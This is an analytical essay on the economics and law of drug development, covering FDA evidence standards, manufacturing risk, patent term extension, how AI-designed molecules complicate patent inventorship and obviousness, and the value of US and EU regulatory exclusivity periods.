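Companies choose which drugs to test, and the standard of proof affects that choice. A company that knows its drug is useless could still profit from testing it if FDA approval were valuable enough. If a trial costs $100 million and the drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, the company breaks even on average when approval is worth $4 billion, because 2.5% of $4 billion is $100 million. If the trial costs $10 million, approval has to be worth only $400 million.

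Requiring two trials nearly eliminates the temptation. The company would pay for the second $100 million trial only if the first succeeded, so it would expect to spend $102.5 million for a one-in-1,600 chance of approval. Approval would have to be worth $164 billion for the company to break even.

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, built a general model of this contest. The regulator first announces a threshold, meaning the largest chance of a lucky pass that it will tolerate. The company, which knows how good its drug is, then decides whether to run a trial and how many patients to enrol. Its expected profit is

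revenue if approved × chance of passing − (fixed cost + cost per patient × number of patients).

A drug that is exactly as good as existing treatment passes with a probability equal to the threshold, however many patients the company enrols. The company would therefore run the smallest trial allowed, and it breaks even when the threshold equals the cost of that trial divided by the revenue. With a cost of $100 million and revenue of $4 billion, the break-even threshold is 2.5%.

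Companies with useless drugs don't seek approval if the threshold is stricter than the critical one, so tightening it further prevents no more bad approvals. It also deters companies with good drugs that would sell modestly. Hossain and colleagues prove that the regulator's best threshold is never stricter than the critical one. It may be looser if the regulator is willing to approve some useless drugs to get more good ones.

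They then put rough public figures into the model. For a cancer drug with lifetime revenue of about $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%, so the 5% standard they assume for the FDA would be stricter than necessary. Their median fixed cost for cancer drugs, which includes research as well as trials, is about $650 million. Dividing that by 5% gives $13 billion, the lifetime revenue at which the 5% standard would fit.

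Cheaper discovery lowers the critical threshold. If AI cut that $650 million by a third, the threshold for a $13 billion drug would fall from 5% to about 3.3%. The regulator would have to require stronger proof just to keep useless drugs as unattractive as they are now. Any payment rule that increases what a company earns when its drug is approved would have the same effect.

The model assumes that companies know whether their drugs work. Most don't, and many believe in drugs that later fail. A high cost of failure deters a company that knows its drug doesn't work and has calculated its expected loss, but not one that expects its drug to pass. The regulator has to rely on the trial itself to screen out ineffective drugs from companies that believe in them, so the false-positive table is a better guide than the model for those companies.

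A useless drug is also unlikely to earn as much as a good one. Hossain and colleagues argue that doctors and later studies would usually expose it before it became a blockbuster. That weakens the temptation to test useless drugs when a trial is expensive enough to require blockbuster sales, but a company with a $10 million trial needs only $400 million in sales.

### Matching the proof to the doubt

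In an essay for the Petrie-Flom Center, Epstein and Niazi propose that the FDA should state which uncertainty each major evidence requirement is meant to settle. The agency should accept a validated model, laboratory data or a small targeted study if that can settle it, and insist on a randomised trial in people if nothing else can.

Their best example is the biosimilar, a near-copy of a biologic drug. Laboratory instruments can compare the copy with the original in great detail, and doctors already know what the original does in patients, so another trial of whether the copy works may add very little. At the other extreme, they would insist on a full trial for a hypothetical Alzheimer's drug aimed at a mechanism that nobody has shown to change the disease.

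The June draft goes some way towards this. A company with a drug like zasocitinib could cite trials of Sotyktu as evidence that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis. It would still have to show that its own molecule works and is safe, and Arnold & Porter note that relying on a rival's data can raise patent and exclusivity problems. However, the rule would make approval cheapest for drugs aimed at targets that other drugs have already proved, which many companies are pursuing anyway, while companies trying new targets would still bear the full cost.

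In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company would define what question the model is used to answer, assess how heavily the decision depends on the model and how serious a mistake would be, and show that the model is reliable enough for that use. The draft does not cover AI used in discovery, so a company need not justify how its software designed a molecule. The FDA has since asked for ideas on using AI in early trials, without setting new legal requirements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

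AI predictions could also be used in a trial's statistical analysis. Goodwin's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials* describes the FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers believed beforehand. If an AI model supplied that starting belief, an overconfident model would make a weak trial look convincing. Epstein and Niazi want companies to test such models against what happened to real patients, and to show reviewers the training data, the assumptions and the ways the models fail.

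The principle is sound, but someone has to decide how much uncertainty remains, and the company applying has an incentive to say that little does. An understaffed agency may find it easier to require two trials for every drug than to argue over each one. Anyone who favors flexible standards should therefore also favor paying for more reviewers. Fees are about $30 million per new drug, so extra review capacity would cost little compared with the trials that better judgement could make unnecessary.

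### From molecule to factory

Approval also depends on whether the company can make the drug. Chemists may have produced the first few grams by a slow route that no factory could use, so they have to find one that is safe, cheap and repeatable. Larger batches are also harder to cool. A 1,000-litre tank holds 1,000 times as much liquid as a one-litre flask of the same shape but has only 100 times as much surface to lose heat through, so a reaction that stays cool in the flask may overheat in the tank.

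The FDA has tried to delay some of this expense until a drug has shown promise. *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (FDA, 2026) says that companies often submit more manufacturing data than a first human trial needs and could save 6 to 12 months by supplying only what that phase requires. Companies would still have to do the remaining work if the drug succeeds.

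The factory has to be running before approval, because FDA inspectors may need to see it making the drug. Problems there can delay a drug even if its trials succeeded. Under the proposed fee agreement, a company could meet with the FDA after a bad inspection to discuss fixing the problems, and the agency could extend its deadline once, by three months, according to Arnold & Porter.

Companies therefore invest while the drug may still fail. Suppose the invented pill from the first section, which earned $250 million a year under exclusivity, needed a $200 million plant that took three years to build. By DiMasi's success rates, a drug entering phase 3 has about a 56% chance of approval. Building at that point would carry a 44% chance of wasting the money, an expected loss of $88 million. Waiting for approval would risk losing three years of protected sales, worth $420 million after allowing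 for the chance of failure, so the company would build early.

A company that could charge only the cost of production would have no financial reason to build a plant that might stand idle. Whoever paid for the trials would also have to pay for the plant and accept that risk, as the American government did for Covid-19 vaccines in Operation Warp Speed.

The size of the risk depends heavily on the kind of drug.

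| Kind of drug | How companies make it | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecule, such as zasocitinib | Chemical reactions, then pressing into pills | Finding a good route; each pill is often cheap |
| Biologic, such as an antibody | Living cells in large tanks, then purification and sterile filling | Specialised plants that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Cell therapy from a patient's own cells | Staff collect, alter, grow and return each patient's cells | A separate batch for every patient |

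Quality control widens the cost gap between pills and cell therapies. If testing a batch costs $10,000, it adds one cent to each pill in a batch of a million, but $10,000 to a cell therapy made from a patient's own cells. If that therapy's batch fails, a very sick person may have to wait for another. Cells used to make biologics also respond to small changes in temperature or nutrients, so a company that changes its manufacturing process has to show that the product has stayed the same.

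AI could lower manufacturing costs by favouring molecules that are easy to make, and software may also improve production. But manufacturers would still need sterile rooms, trained staff and tests on every batch. For a cell therapy, these costs recur with each new patient, even after the sponsor has recovered what it spent on discovery.

### A cancer drug runs short

Cisplatin shows that approval and a low price do not guarantee supply. The FDA approved it in 1978, and doctors use it to treat testicular, ovarian, lung and other cancers. Its patents expired long ago, and several companies sell cheap generic versions.

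In late 2022, FDA inspectors found serious quality-control failures, including shredded records, at a factory in India owned by Intas Pharmaceuticals, which supplied about half of the cisplatin used in the United States. Intas stopped production, and other manufacturers could not quickly fill the gap. When the National Comprehensive Cancer Network surveyed major American cancer centres in May 2023, 70% reported a shortage of cisplatin. The FDA allowed imports of a Chinese version that it had not approved, but the shortage lasted into 2024.

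Hospitals had bought mainly on price, since they could see what a vial cost but not how well its maker ran the factory. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to spend money on better quality control or on spare capacity that might never be used. In the invented market from the first section, a generic company selling pills at $1.10 loses 10 cents for each pill it fails to supply, while a company with exclusivity loses $5. The exclusive seller has far more reason to avoid running out, but if its factory closes, no other company may legally supply the drug. A buyer who wants both a low price and a secure supply has to pay for a second factory in some way other than through the price of the pills.

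## Patents when AI designs the molecule

A drug's main patent usually covers the molecule and doesn't directly protect the trials that show it works. But by keeping copies off the market, it lets the owner charge prices that pay for those trials. Roin (2009), in *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability*, put a generic company's average spending to get a copy approved at about $2 million, when originators were spending hundreds of millions on trials.

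Patents are a roundabout way to pay for drug trials. A patent examiner decides whether the molecule is new and whether a skilled chemist would have found it obvious, without considering what the trials will cost or how badly patients need the drug. The basic patent term is also the same for every drug. AI could widen this mismatch by making molecules easy to find, and so harder to patent, without making trials cheaper.

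### The patent clock

A patent's 20-year term starts when the company files, so part of it passes while the drug is still in trials. Syed's *Does Pharma Need Patents?* (2025) says companies typically file at about the time they ask to begin testing in people. The Hatch-Waxman Act, which opened the way for generics, also gave originators back some of this lost time. According to the USPTO's *Patent Term Extension for Delays at other Agencies under 35 U.S.C. 156* (2024), Congress wanted to compensate owners for the early years when they hold a patent but cannot yet sell the product.

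The U.S. Code's *Extension of patent term* gives a company back half the time it spent on human trials and all the time the FDA spent on review, counting only time after the patent was granted. The extension cannot exceed five years, and the extended patent cannot last more than 14 years after approval. A company may extend only one patent for each drug, and during the extra years that patent covers only the approved uses.

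Protection after approval is therefore the time left on the patent plus the smallest of these three amounts:

- five years
- half the trial time plus the review time
- 14 years minus the time left

The examples below assume that the patent office grants the patent within two years, so that all the trial time counts.

| Filing to start of trials | Trials | Review | Left at approval | Extension | Protected years on sale |
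|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 years | 1 year | 11 years | 3 years | 14 |
| 2 years | 8 years | 1 year | 9 years | 5 years | 14 |
| 2 years | 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 5 years | 12 |
| 2 years | 14 years | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 8 |
| 5 years | 8 years | 1 year | 6 years | 5 years | 11 |

These results are close to the 10 to 14 years of protection that Roin says drugs with strong patents usually get. A drug on zasocitinib's schedule would have a little over seven years between the request to start trials and the FDA's decision. It would get the full 14 years of protection if its owner had filed for its patent two years before that request.

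The formula leaves drugs that take longer to test with fewer protected years. At $250 million a year, the hypothetical pill from the first section would earn $3.5 billion in 14 protected years, but only $2 billion if a longer trial left it with eight, even though that trial would probably cost more. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid such drugs, and the economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams have found signs that they do so in cancer research.

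If a company files for a patent only once it has its molecule, faster discovery does not add years of protection. Filing too early can shorten the protection, as the last row shows. This matters for AI companies because they can produce a structure that looks patentable long before they have the money to test it.

Companies can also patent later changes to a drug, such as a new dose or a slow-release version. Critics call this evergreening when it prolongs protection for little benefit. If a generic company challenges a patent the originator has listed with the FDA, and the originator sues in time, the agency normally has to delay the generic's approval for 30 months. Syed cites estimates that such practices raise American drug prices by $3.5 billion to $6.2 billion a year, but notes that the estimates leave out any research the extra profits encourage.

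He also counted 2,872 new drug products approved between 1990 and 2023, leaving out four years with poor data. Almost 70% were new versions or uses of existing drugs, and the FDA had rated 86% of those as offering no significant advance.

### Paying for the molecule or for the proof

Syed's case against drug patents builds on his distinction between knowledge of a compound and proof that it works in people. He argues that finding compounds and testing them in people should be organised in opposite ways. Only about one in a thousand compounds gets from the early search into human trials, but each attempt is cheap, so patients gain when many teams try different ideas, with some overlap. A trial is much more likely to succeed and costs far more, so having two companies test the same compound is wasteful.

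American patent law already follows this pattern to some extent. An applicant must show a practical use for a compound, so most patents come near the end of laboratory work. In 2005 the Supreme Court confirmed that rivals may use a patented compound in research reasonably related to an FDA application. Patents therefore do little to coordinate the early search, but they usually give one company control of each compound by the start of trials.

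Syed argues that drugs need special protection only because the law requires expensive trials and then lets copiers rely on the results. Without that combination, he thinks, drug companies could manage with secrecy and a head start, as firms in many other industries do. He would phase out drug patents and instead give companies a period of protection for completing the trials.

Syed's argument is strongest on trials. He estimates that they account for about 70% of development costs, which fits DiMasi's cash figures, but discovery's share is larger once the return investors expect is included. He claims that discovery needs no special protection but leaves the full defence of that claim to a later article. His fallback argument is that a compound has no commercial value without trial data, so protecting the data would protect the compound too. Cheap AI design helps his case, because a company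 that spent little on finding a molecule has little to recover except the cost of testing it.

### Drugs that companies drop

If companies rely on patents to recover the cost of trials, they may never test a drug that lacks one. Roin found that companies screen compounds for patentability at least three times before human trials. Scientists drop unpatentable compounds when a project begins. A patent lawyer checks the few that remain after laboratory work, and lawyers review the chosen candidate again shortly before the company applies to test it in people.

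His evidence comes from chemistry textbooks, interviews with people in the industry, and the experience of university researchers looking for partners. It also includes a 1962 change in American policy that made it hard for companies to patent compounds created by government-funded chemists. Companies stopped screening those compounds for medical use and resumed only after a government investigation forced another change.

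Roin could not count the useful drugs that patients have lost, because companies abandon them too early for anyone to know which would have worked. The loss must be somewhat smaller than it looks, since a company that drops one molecule may develop a similar, patentable one that does the same job. But his evidence shows that companies reject drugs for reasons unrelated to their medical value.

The obviousness rule denies patents to compounds that scientists would reasonably have expected to succeed, so the candidates that look best at the start can be the hardest to protect. Roin raised this concern before modern AI, but it applies directly to software that improves early predictions of which compounds will succeed.

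### Who invented the molecule?

US patent law requires a human inventor, as the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The European Patent Office has reached a similar result. In the US, the inventor must also have had a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, which lawyers call conception. Kim (2026), in *When AI drives discovery*, notes that the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) confirmed in November 2025 that this test applies whether or not the inventor used AI.

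It is settled that AI cannot be the inventor, but much less clear whether someone who receives a molecule from software has conceived it. Aarti Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used generative models to design antibiotics, producing nearly 30 million structures. After filtering, the team took 22 forward for synthesis and testing, and one was potent against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infection. Nobody on the team knew its structure until the software generated it. The researchers had defined the problem and the criteria, but American patent law does not treat identifying a problem as inventing its solution.

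If a human colleague instead of an AI had proposed the molecule's structure, lawyers would ask whether the colleague was a joint inventor. Under the USPTO's guidance, examiners treat AI as a laboratory tool and do not ask this question about it. Critics object that this confuses who may be named as an inventor with who had the idea. The office could grant a patent to people whose own idea was incomplete. A court could later find that they had not invented the drug, and the owner could not fix the patent by naming the AI as an inventor.

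Kim, a patent lawyer, describes a hypothetical case in which AI designs a peptide drug, chooses the disease and specifies the laboratory tests. Years after approval, with about a year of regulatory exclusivity left, a generic company argues that the patent is invalid because no human invented the peptide. The patent would otherwise protect the drug for another decade. If the drug's developer knew that AI had designed the peptide and named human inventors anyway, the generic company could also accuse it of misleading the patent office.

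She advises companies to build human decisions into the claimed invention, such as by attaching a fatty acid to make the peptide last longer in the body, or by choosing a formulation, a dose or a group of patients. Researchers who decide how to modify a peptide count as its inventors, even though it may count as new largely because of the part AI designed. This is sensible advice for a company, but it encourages the layering of smaller patents that Syed criticises, and some changes may do more to secure a patent than to help patients.

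One proposed remedy is for Congress to let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming an inventor. That would stop a company from losing its patent over how it used software. It would also give the usual 20-year term to someone who had done little more than run a program, which makes sense only if the real purpose of the patent is to pay for the trials.

### When software makes drugs obvious

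Obviousness could become a bigger problem than inventorship, because human involvement does not solve it. Examiners and courts ask whether an invention would have been obvious to an imaginary person of ordinary skill in the field. In *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), a dispute over heart-monitoring technology, the Federal Circuit accepted that this person could have access to machine learning. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026) examines what that could mean for drugs.

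Courts would have to decide whether the imaginary chemist also knows biology and AI, and which model the chemist uses, although many models are secret and give results that others cannot easily reproduce. They would also have to judge how much skill it takes to adjust a model or select its training data. Scholars have suggested replacing the imaginary person with a team, a machine, or someone using the best available model. Ni would eventually replace the obviousness test for AI-developed drugs with one of "inventive commercial viability", and have the FDA advise the patent office on technical questions.

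It is hard to predict how far courts will go in finding AI-designed molecules obvious. Roin argued that high-throughput screening, an older technology in which robots test huge numbers of compounds, probably protects drugs from obviousness challenges, because no single compound looks likely to work beforehand. The same reasoning could protect patents on many AI-designed molecules. If a model proposes 1,000 structures and one works, nobody could reasonably have expected that one to succeed, but a challenger has a much better argument if the model proposes ten and eight work. Patents would then become weakest where the software is most reliable, and a molecule could become too obvious to patent years before anyone knew whether it helped patients.

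A company can also lose a patent because someone has already described the molecule in prior art, the legal term for earlier public information. Roin found that drug companies already create this problem for themselves by filing applications that cover large numbers of compounds and later giving up most of them, since the descriptions stay public. University researchers also create it by publishing before they file.

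AI makes it far easier to disclose molecules, whether by accident or on purpose. If the antibiotic team had published every structure its software generated, it would have described more than a million molecules for each one it took forward. Rai warns in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges* that such speculative lists could prevent researchers who later do the careful work from getting patents.

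Earlier disclosure can defeat a patent, but how the law should treat machine-generated lists is still unsettled, and the USPTO asked for public comments on it in 2024. Even if a list prevented a patent on the molecule, a company might still patent a new medical use of it, and Roin notes that this can keep generics out when that is the drug's only approved use. But the new use would also have to be non-obvious, and AI is getting better at suggesting uses too.

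### What AI companies are patenting

The main data on patents for AI-designed molecules come from *What patents on AI-derived drugs reveal*, which Janet Freilich and Arti Rai published in *Science* in 2025. They worried that AI companies were claiming molecules before testing them enough to know whether they worked. A reply on the patent-law blog IPKat, *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?*, describes their method and disputes their conclusion.

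Freilich and Rai started with more than 100 companies that presented themselves as AI drug developers and examined 77 of their patents on compounds. They compared each with a patent from a company outside that group. The two patents in each pair came from the same law firm and from companies in the same size class, and their dates were within two years of each other.

| What the patent contained | AI companies | Other companies |
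|---|---|---|
| Any tests in living animals | 23% | 47% |
| Average number of compounds tested in animals | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Tests of how the body handles the drug, or of toxicity | 12% | 26% |
| A specific formulation | 1% | 14% |

Freilich and Rai fear that these patents will discourage other companies from developing the molecules, while the owners struggle to find partners because they have so little evidence. The drugs could then go untested.

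In her IPKat reply, Rose Hughes points out that patent offices do not require animal data and that most of the comparison patents had none either. A company may leave results out of the patent, and a prospective partner will ask to see them. Small biotech firms also filed early to attract investors long before AI. She adds that AI companies listed about as many compounds per patent as the others, whereas she would expect them to list more if they were claiming everything their software produced.

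Hughes is right that the study does not show that AI companies file earlier, or that their patents block anyone. The comparison group may also have used AI without mentioning it. But a company's intention to develop a drug is weak reassurance when the company may run out of money first. Researchers could test directly whether these patents keep drugs from being developed by tracking which molecules in the 77 patents entered trials and which ones rivals avoided.

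Rai's proposals concentrate on reliability. Applicants would have to provide better evidence that an invention works, and speculative disclosures would have to meet a similar standard before they could defeat someone else's patent. Applicants who reported careful use of AI would receive some protection against challenges over inventorship and obviousness. Applicants now have good reason not to disclose their use of AI, and Rai found that patents on drugs probably derived with AI contain almost no information about how their owners used it.

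Higher standards could make it harder for start-ups to raise money. Rai acknowledges evidence that early patents help them do so, and a young company may need that money to produce the better evidence. Treating machine-generated lists more sceptically as prior art looks like the safer reform, because whoever does the testing could still get a patent. Rai suggests that rewards tied directly to safety requirements may eventually work better than patents if reliable discovery no longer needs people but drugs still need expensive trials.

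*Pharmaceutical patents and data exclusivity in an age of AI-driven drug discovery*, written by legal adviser Christopher Garrison for Medicines Law & Policy, outlines where this could lead. Companies have long argued that the rising cost and risk of development justify stronger protection. If AI lowers both, Garrison argues, governments should consider reducing protection, or the industry could become more profitable. In another scenario, AI-designed drugs become unpatentable and companies stop investing in them. Governments might then rewrite patent law, or base protection on how much a company invested.

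The case for weaker patent protection depends on AI making all of drug development cheaper. By the earlier estimate, free design alone would save roughly a quarter of the cash spent on each drug, which would justify a modest cut in protection at most. Losing patents is a more serious danger, because it could remove the reward for trials while leaving most of their cost.

### Why companies and investors want patents

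Drug companies have told researchers for decades that they depend on patents more than other industries do. Edwin Mansfield's 1986 survey found that 65% of new drugs would not have reached the market without patents. Other surveys, which Syed lists, found that firms in most industries relied more on secrecy or being first, with drugs a clear exception. Companies have an interest in giving that answer, but Roin showed that they do drop drugs with weak patents. The surveys don't show whether a different form of exclusivity of the same length would work equally well.

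Roin cites an estimate that drug research in the United States gains an extra year of life for every $6,750 spent, while most studies value such a year at $75,000 to $150,000. Even if the true cost were several times higher, patients would lose more from drugs that were never developed than from years of high prices. This supports patents only to the extent that the drugs would not exist without them, but it is reasonable to assume that many would not under the present system.

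Patents also discourage companies from repeating each other's trials, which would waste money and use up scarce volunteers. Syed agrees that someone has to prevent this but thinks the FDA could do it. A patent does not stop a rival from testing a different molecule that works the same way, which is how both Sotyktu and zasocitinib came to be tested in patients.

Investors also prefer patents because a company can own one before it starts trials, when it most needs money, and can license or sell it. Protection that begins at approval comes years later, and in the meantime a rival might test the same compound and finish first. Roin reports that venture capitalists expect strong patents before they invest in biotechnology, and that university scientists find it almost impossible to interest companies in a drug without one. Any replacement for patents would have to give investors something they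 can rely on before the trial begins.

Abolishing drug patents would also conflict with TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires most members to offer patents in every field of technology for at least 20 years from filing. A country that excluded drugs could face a trade dispute. Governments have more room to change the rules on inventorship and obviousness, because TRIPS does not define an inventor or specify exactly what counts as obvious. Under Syed's plan, companies would give up their drug patents in return for protection of their trial data, which might avoid the conflict if the exchange was voluntary.

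## Exclusivity periods for drugs that pass clinical trials

An exclusivity period begins when a regulator approves a drug, so it rewards the company that completed the trials even if the molecule can't be patented. That makes it a natural substitute for patents if AI leaves many molecules too obvious to patent or without a human inventor. The United States and the European Union already grant these periods alongside patents, and a copier normally has to wait for whichever lasts longer. Exclusivity usually expires before a strong patent does, so it matters mainly for drugs without one, which have no other protection from copies.

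### How a regulator blocks a copy

To get a generic approved, a company shows that its pill contains the same active ingredient as the original and that the body absorbs it in the same way, then asks the regulator to rely on the originator's trials for everything else. The regulator refuses that request during an exclusivity period, so the originator does not have to sue and no court has to decide whether the molecule was obvious.

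In the United States, the FDA will not accept a generic application for a new small-molecule drug until five years after the drug's approval. Review then takes time, so the first generic usually arrives later. A generic company that challenges one of the originator's patents may apply after four years, but if the originator sues, the wait can last seven and a half years from the original drug's approval. Makers of biosimilars may also apply after four years, but the FDA cannot approve their products until 12 years after the original biologic's approval.

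Drugs for rare diseases get seven years of a stronger protection called market exclusivity, during which the FDA may not approve the same drug for the same disease, even if a second company has run its own trials. Durvasula and Ouellette note in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* that data exclusivity and market exclusivity have similar effects in practice, because few companies would pay to repeat the trials. This is true of exact copies, but the maker of a slightly different molecule has to run trials anyway, so data exclusivity doesn't stop it.

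A company that runs new trials of a known drug, for example to support a new use or dose, can get three years of exclusivity. This blocks only copies of the change that the trials supported, so generics of the older version stay on sale.

### Europe's new rules

The EU has just changed its exclusivity periods. The new laws enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. *The EU Pharma Package* (2026), by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that drugs whose makers apply for approval before the new rules take effect will stay under the old ones.

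Under the EU's old rules, a new drug gets eight years in which companies making copies cannot use its trial data, then two years of market protection, in which regulators can process a copy but nobody can sell it. The reform keeps the eight years and cuts the automatic market protection to one year. The European Commission wanted to reduce the eight years to six, and the Parliament wanted seven and a half, but the national governments' position prevailed.

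Companies can earn up to two further years of market protection, one from each of these routes:

- The company wins approval for a new use during the eight years, and regulators judge that it brings a significant clinical benefit over existing treatments.
- The drug meets an unmet medical need, or it contains a new active ingredient and its maker has met certain conditions on how it ran the trials and where it applied.

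For a new active ingredient, a company has to meet only two of three conditions: comparing the drug with a relevant existing treatment, testing its benefit in more than one EU country, and applying in the EU no later than 90 days after the first application elsewhere. A company that skips the comparison has to justify why it was not feasible.

Total protection cannot exceed 11 years, or 12 if the company uses a voucher earned by developing a priority antibiotic, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026). Eleven years was also the maximum under the old system, so the reform mostly changes what a company must do to reach it. National governments will also be able to require companies to supply enough of a protected drug to meet patients' needs.

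The European Parliament's *Background note* lists separate periods of market exclusivity for rare-disease drugs: nine years for most, 11 for those that address a high unmet need, and four for those that regulators approve based on published literature. Bird & Bird describe another four-year period for companies that find new uses for old drugs. To qualify, the drug must never have had data exclusivity, or its first approval must be at least 25 years old.

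### What a protected year is worth

Suppose that trials cost $1 billion for each approved drug, counting failures and the return owed to investors up to launch. The drug earns $200 million a year until copies arrive and nothing afterwards, and investors want 10% a year. A profit of $200 million at the end of the first year is then worth $182 million at launch, and the same profit at the end of the tenth year is worth only $77 million. In millions of dollars, *n* protected years are worth

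200 × (1 − 1/1.1ⁿ) / 0.1.

| Years without copies | Where a company could get them | Value at launch | Yearly profit needed to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | US, new trials of a known drug | $0.50 billion | $402 million |
| 5 | US, new small molecule | $0.76 billion | $264 million |
| 7 | US, rare disease | $0.97 billion | $205 million |
| 9 | EU, new standard period | $1.15 billion | $174 million |
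| 11 | EU, with both extensions | $1.30 billion | $154 million |
| 12 | US, biologic | $1.36 billion | $147 million |

The company breaks even after about 7.3 years, when 1.1ⁿ equals 2. An American company with an unpatentable pill would lose money on the basic five-year period, while a biologic with the same costs and sales would make a comfortable profit. The difference between the two periods is worth $600 million, so a company that expects weak patents has a strong reason to develop an antibody even where a pill would serve patients just as well.

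If trials cost a fifth less, the company needs 5.4 years to break even, and if they cost a fifth more, it needs 9.6. With DiMasi's capitalised figure of $1.46 billion for human trials, it would need almost 14 years, longer than any period in the table. Sales matter even more than trial costs. A drug earning $1 billion a year would recover the original $1 billion in 13 months, so a period long enough for the lower-selling drug would give this one years of earnings beyond what investors required.

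By the same arithmetic, a conditional tenth year of EU exclusivity is worth roughly $77 million at launch if all the drug's profit comes from Europe, and $19 million if a quarter of it does. An average phase 3 programme costs $255 million, so the extra year will rarely pay for a separate trial against an existing treatment. But a company already planning a trial might use a rival drug in place of a placebo, or add hospitals in a second country, to qualify for the extra year.

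### The Orphan Drug Act

The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which has the longest record of these schemes, offers seven years of exclusivity for drugs against diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Companies brought fewer than ten such drugs to market in the decade before the Act. Today rare-disease drugs make up about half of the FDA's new approvals.

Exclusivity is not the only reason companies have developed more drugs for rare diseases. The Orphan Drug Act also gave them a tax credit for half of what they spent on trials, which Congress cut to a quarter in 2017. Genetics has since revealed the causes of many rare diseases, and insurers have been willing to pay very high prices. The economist Wesley Yin tried to isolate the effect of the law by comparing the number of trials for rare diseases with the number for other diseases before and after 1983. He found a lasting increase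 for the more common of the rare diseases, but only a temporary increase for the rarest. Durvasula and Ouellette cite this work as one of many studies showing that companies do more research when they expect to earn more from it.

Yin attributes the increase mainly to the tax credit, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of exclusivity alone. But the pattern fits the break-even calculation. To recover $1 billion in seven years, a company has to earn $205 million a year. That is $20,500 a year per patient if 10,000 patients take the drug, and more than $2 million if only 100 do. Trials for rare diseases are smaller and often cheaper, which leaves less to recover, but exclusivity is still worth little when a drug has very few patients.

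The patient limit also rewards companies for defining diseases narrowly. In later work, Yin found that some of the extra research went into drugs for small subdivisions of common diseases. This is good medicine when the subdivision reflects a real biological difference. AI that sorts patients by their genes will find many more such groups, and regulators will have to decide which count as separate diseases.

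### Colchicine

Doctors have treated gout with colchicine for centuries, and American companies sold the pills for about nine cents each without full FDA approval. In 2006 the agency began pressing makers of unapproved drugs to apply for approval. URL Pharma applied for colchicine and ran a short trial in about 185 people with gout attacks. In 2009 the FDA approved its version, Colcrys, with three years of exclusivity for gout attacks and seven for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease.

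URL sued its competitors, and in 2010 the FDA ordered the remaining unapproved versions off the market. The price rose to nearly $5 a pill. Colcrys had sales of more than $430 million in 2011. In 2012 Takeda, the company now seeking approval for zasocitinib, bought URL for $800 million.

The research benefited patients. The trial showed that a low dose relieved gout attacks about as well as the much higher dose doctors had often used, and 23% of patients on the low dose had diarrhoea, compared with 77% on the high dose. URL also studied dangerous interactions with other drugs. But a public body could have funded the same research for a small fraction of one year's Colcrys sales and left the price at nine cents.

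Three-year exclusivity does not usually cause price rises like this. Colchicine was different because the FDA removed the older versions. Usually, a company that proves a new use for an old drug gets three years of exclusivity, but doctors can still prescribe a cheap generic for that use, whatever its label says, so the company may earn almost nothing from its trial. Durvasula and Ouellette cite evidence that new uses tend to bring smaller gains than new drugs, but still improve patients' health and greatly enlarge a drug's market.

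The EU's new four-year exclusivity period for repurposed drugs could lead to higher prices, although most European governments negotiate prices, which should prevent a fiftyfold increase. Doctors could also choose the older, cheaper version of a drug, which governments cannot easily stop.

### Seven patents and no extra years

The median new small-molecule drug approved in the United States in 1990 had one patent. By 2014, it had seven patents containing 141 legal claims. Durvasula and Ouellette, who compiled these figures, found neither longer protection for companies nor better drugs for patients as patent portfolios grew.

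The average time a drug spent on the market without generic competition stayed about the same, because generic companies challenged more patents as originators acquired more. The asthma drug Singulair, approved in 1998, had a single patent and faced its first generic after 14 years, on the day that patent expired. Esbriet, a treatment for lung scarring approved in 2014, eventually had 20 patents that would have protected it for nearly 19 years, but its first generic arrived after eight years.

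Durvasula and Ouellette measured quality using French regulators' ratings of how much each new drug helps patients and the number of American prescriptions in the first five years. Drugs with more patents did not do reliably better on either measure. Each additional patent was associated with about 4% more clinical trials after approval, though the trials may have led to the patents. Drugs with more patents also tended to have more new forms, such as a tablet in place of a capsule, but there was no clear link between the number of patents and approvals for new diseases or new groups of patients.

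The ratings cover fewer than half of the 780 drugs. The study includes only drugs with new active ingredients, so it leaves out new versions of older drugs, where later patents may delay competition more. It also does not estimate how much research would be lost if protection were shorter. Still, given its main finding, companies cannot easily claim that the extra patents reflect better medicine, and critics cannot claim that the patents have steadily lengthened monopolies, at least for these drugs.

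Durvasula and Ouellette estimate that lawsuits over these patents cost $2 billion to $4 billion a year, or $40 million to $80 million for each new drug. If originators bear half of that, a fixed period with no litigation would save them about $20 million to $40 million a drug. In the earlier example, the twelfth year of exclusivity is worth $64 million at launch, so originators might accept a slightly shorter period in exchange for certainty about when it ends. Patients and generic companies would also know the date in advance.

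The two scholars propose that a company give up its patents in exchange for a set period during which the FDA would refuse to approve generics. Eligibility and the length of the period would depend on how much benefit the drug adds for patients, and the scheme could require companies to disclose evidence of that benefit. Companies that kept their patents would lose some existing regulatory benefits. The proposal builds on bills in Congress between 2011 and 2016 that at one point had 48 Republican and 47 Democratic cosponsors, though none became law.

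### Syed's choice

Once the FDA had approved a drug and the company was ready to sell it, Syed would also let the company either keep its patents or waive them in return for exclusivity. A company that had never applied for a patent would qualify for exclusivity too, which matters for AI-designed molecules that nobody can patent. Syed would keep patents available partly because of the TRIPS agreement, and partly as a fallback in case the rewards under the new system are badly set.

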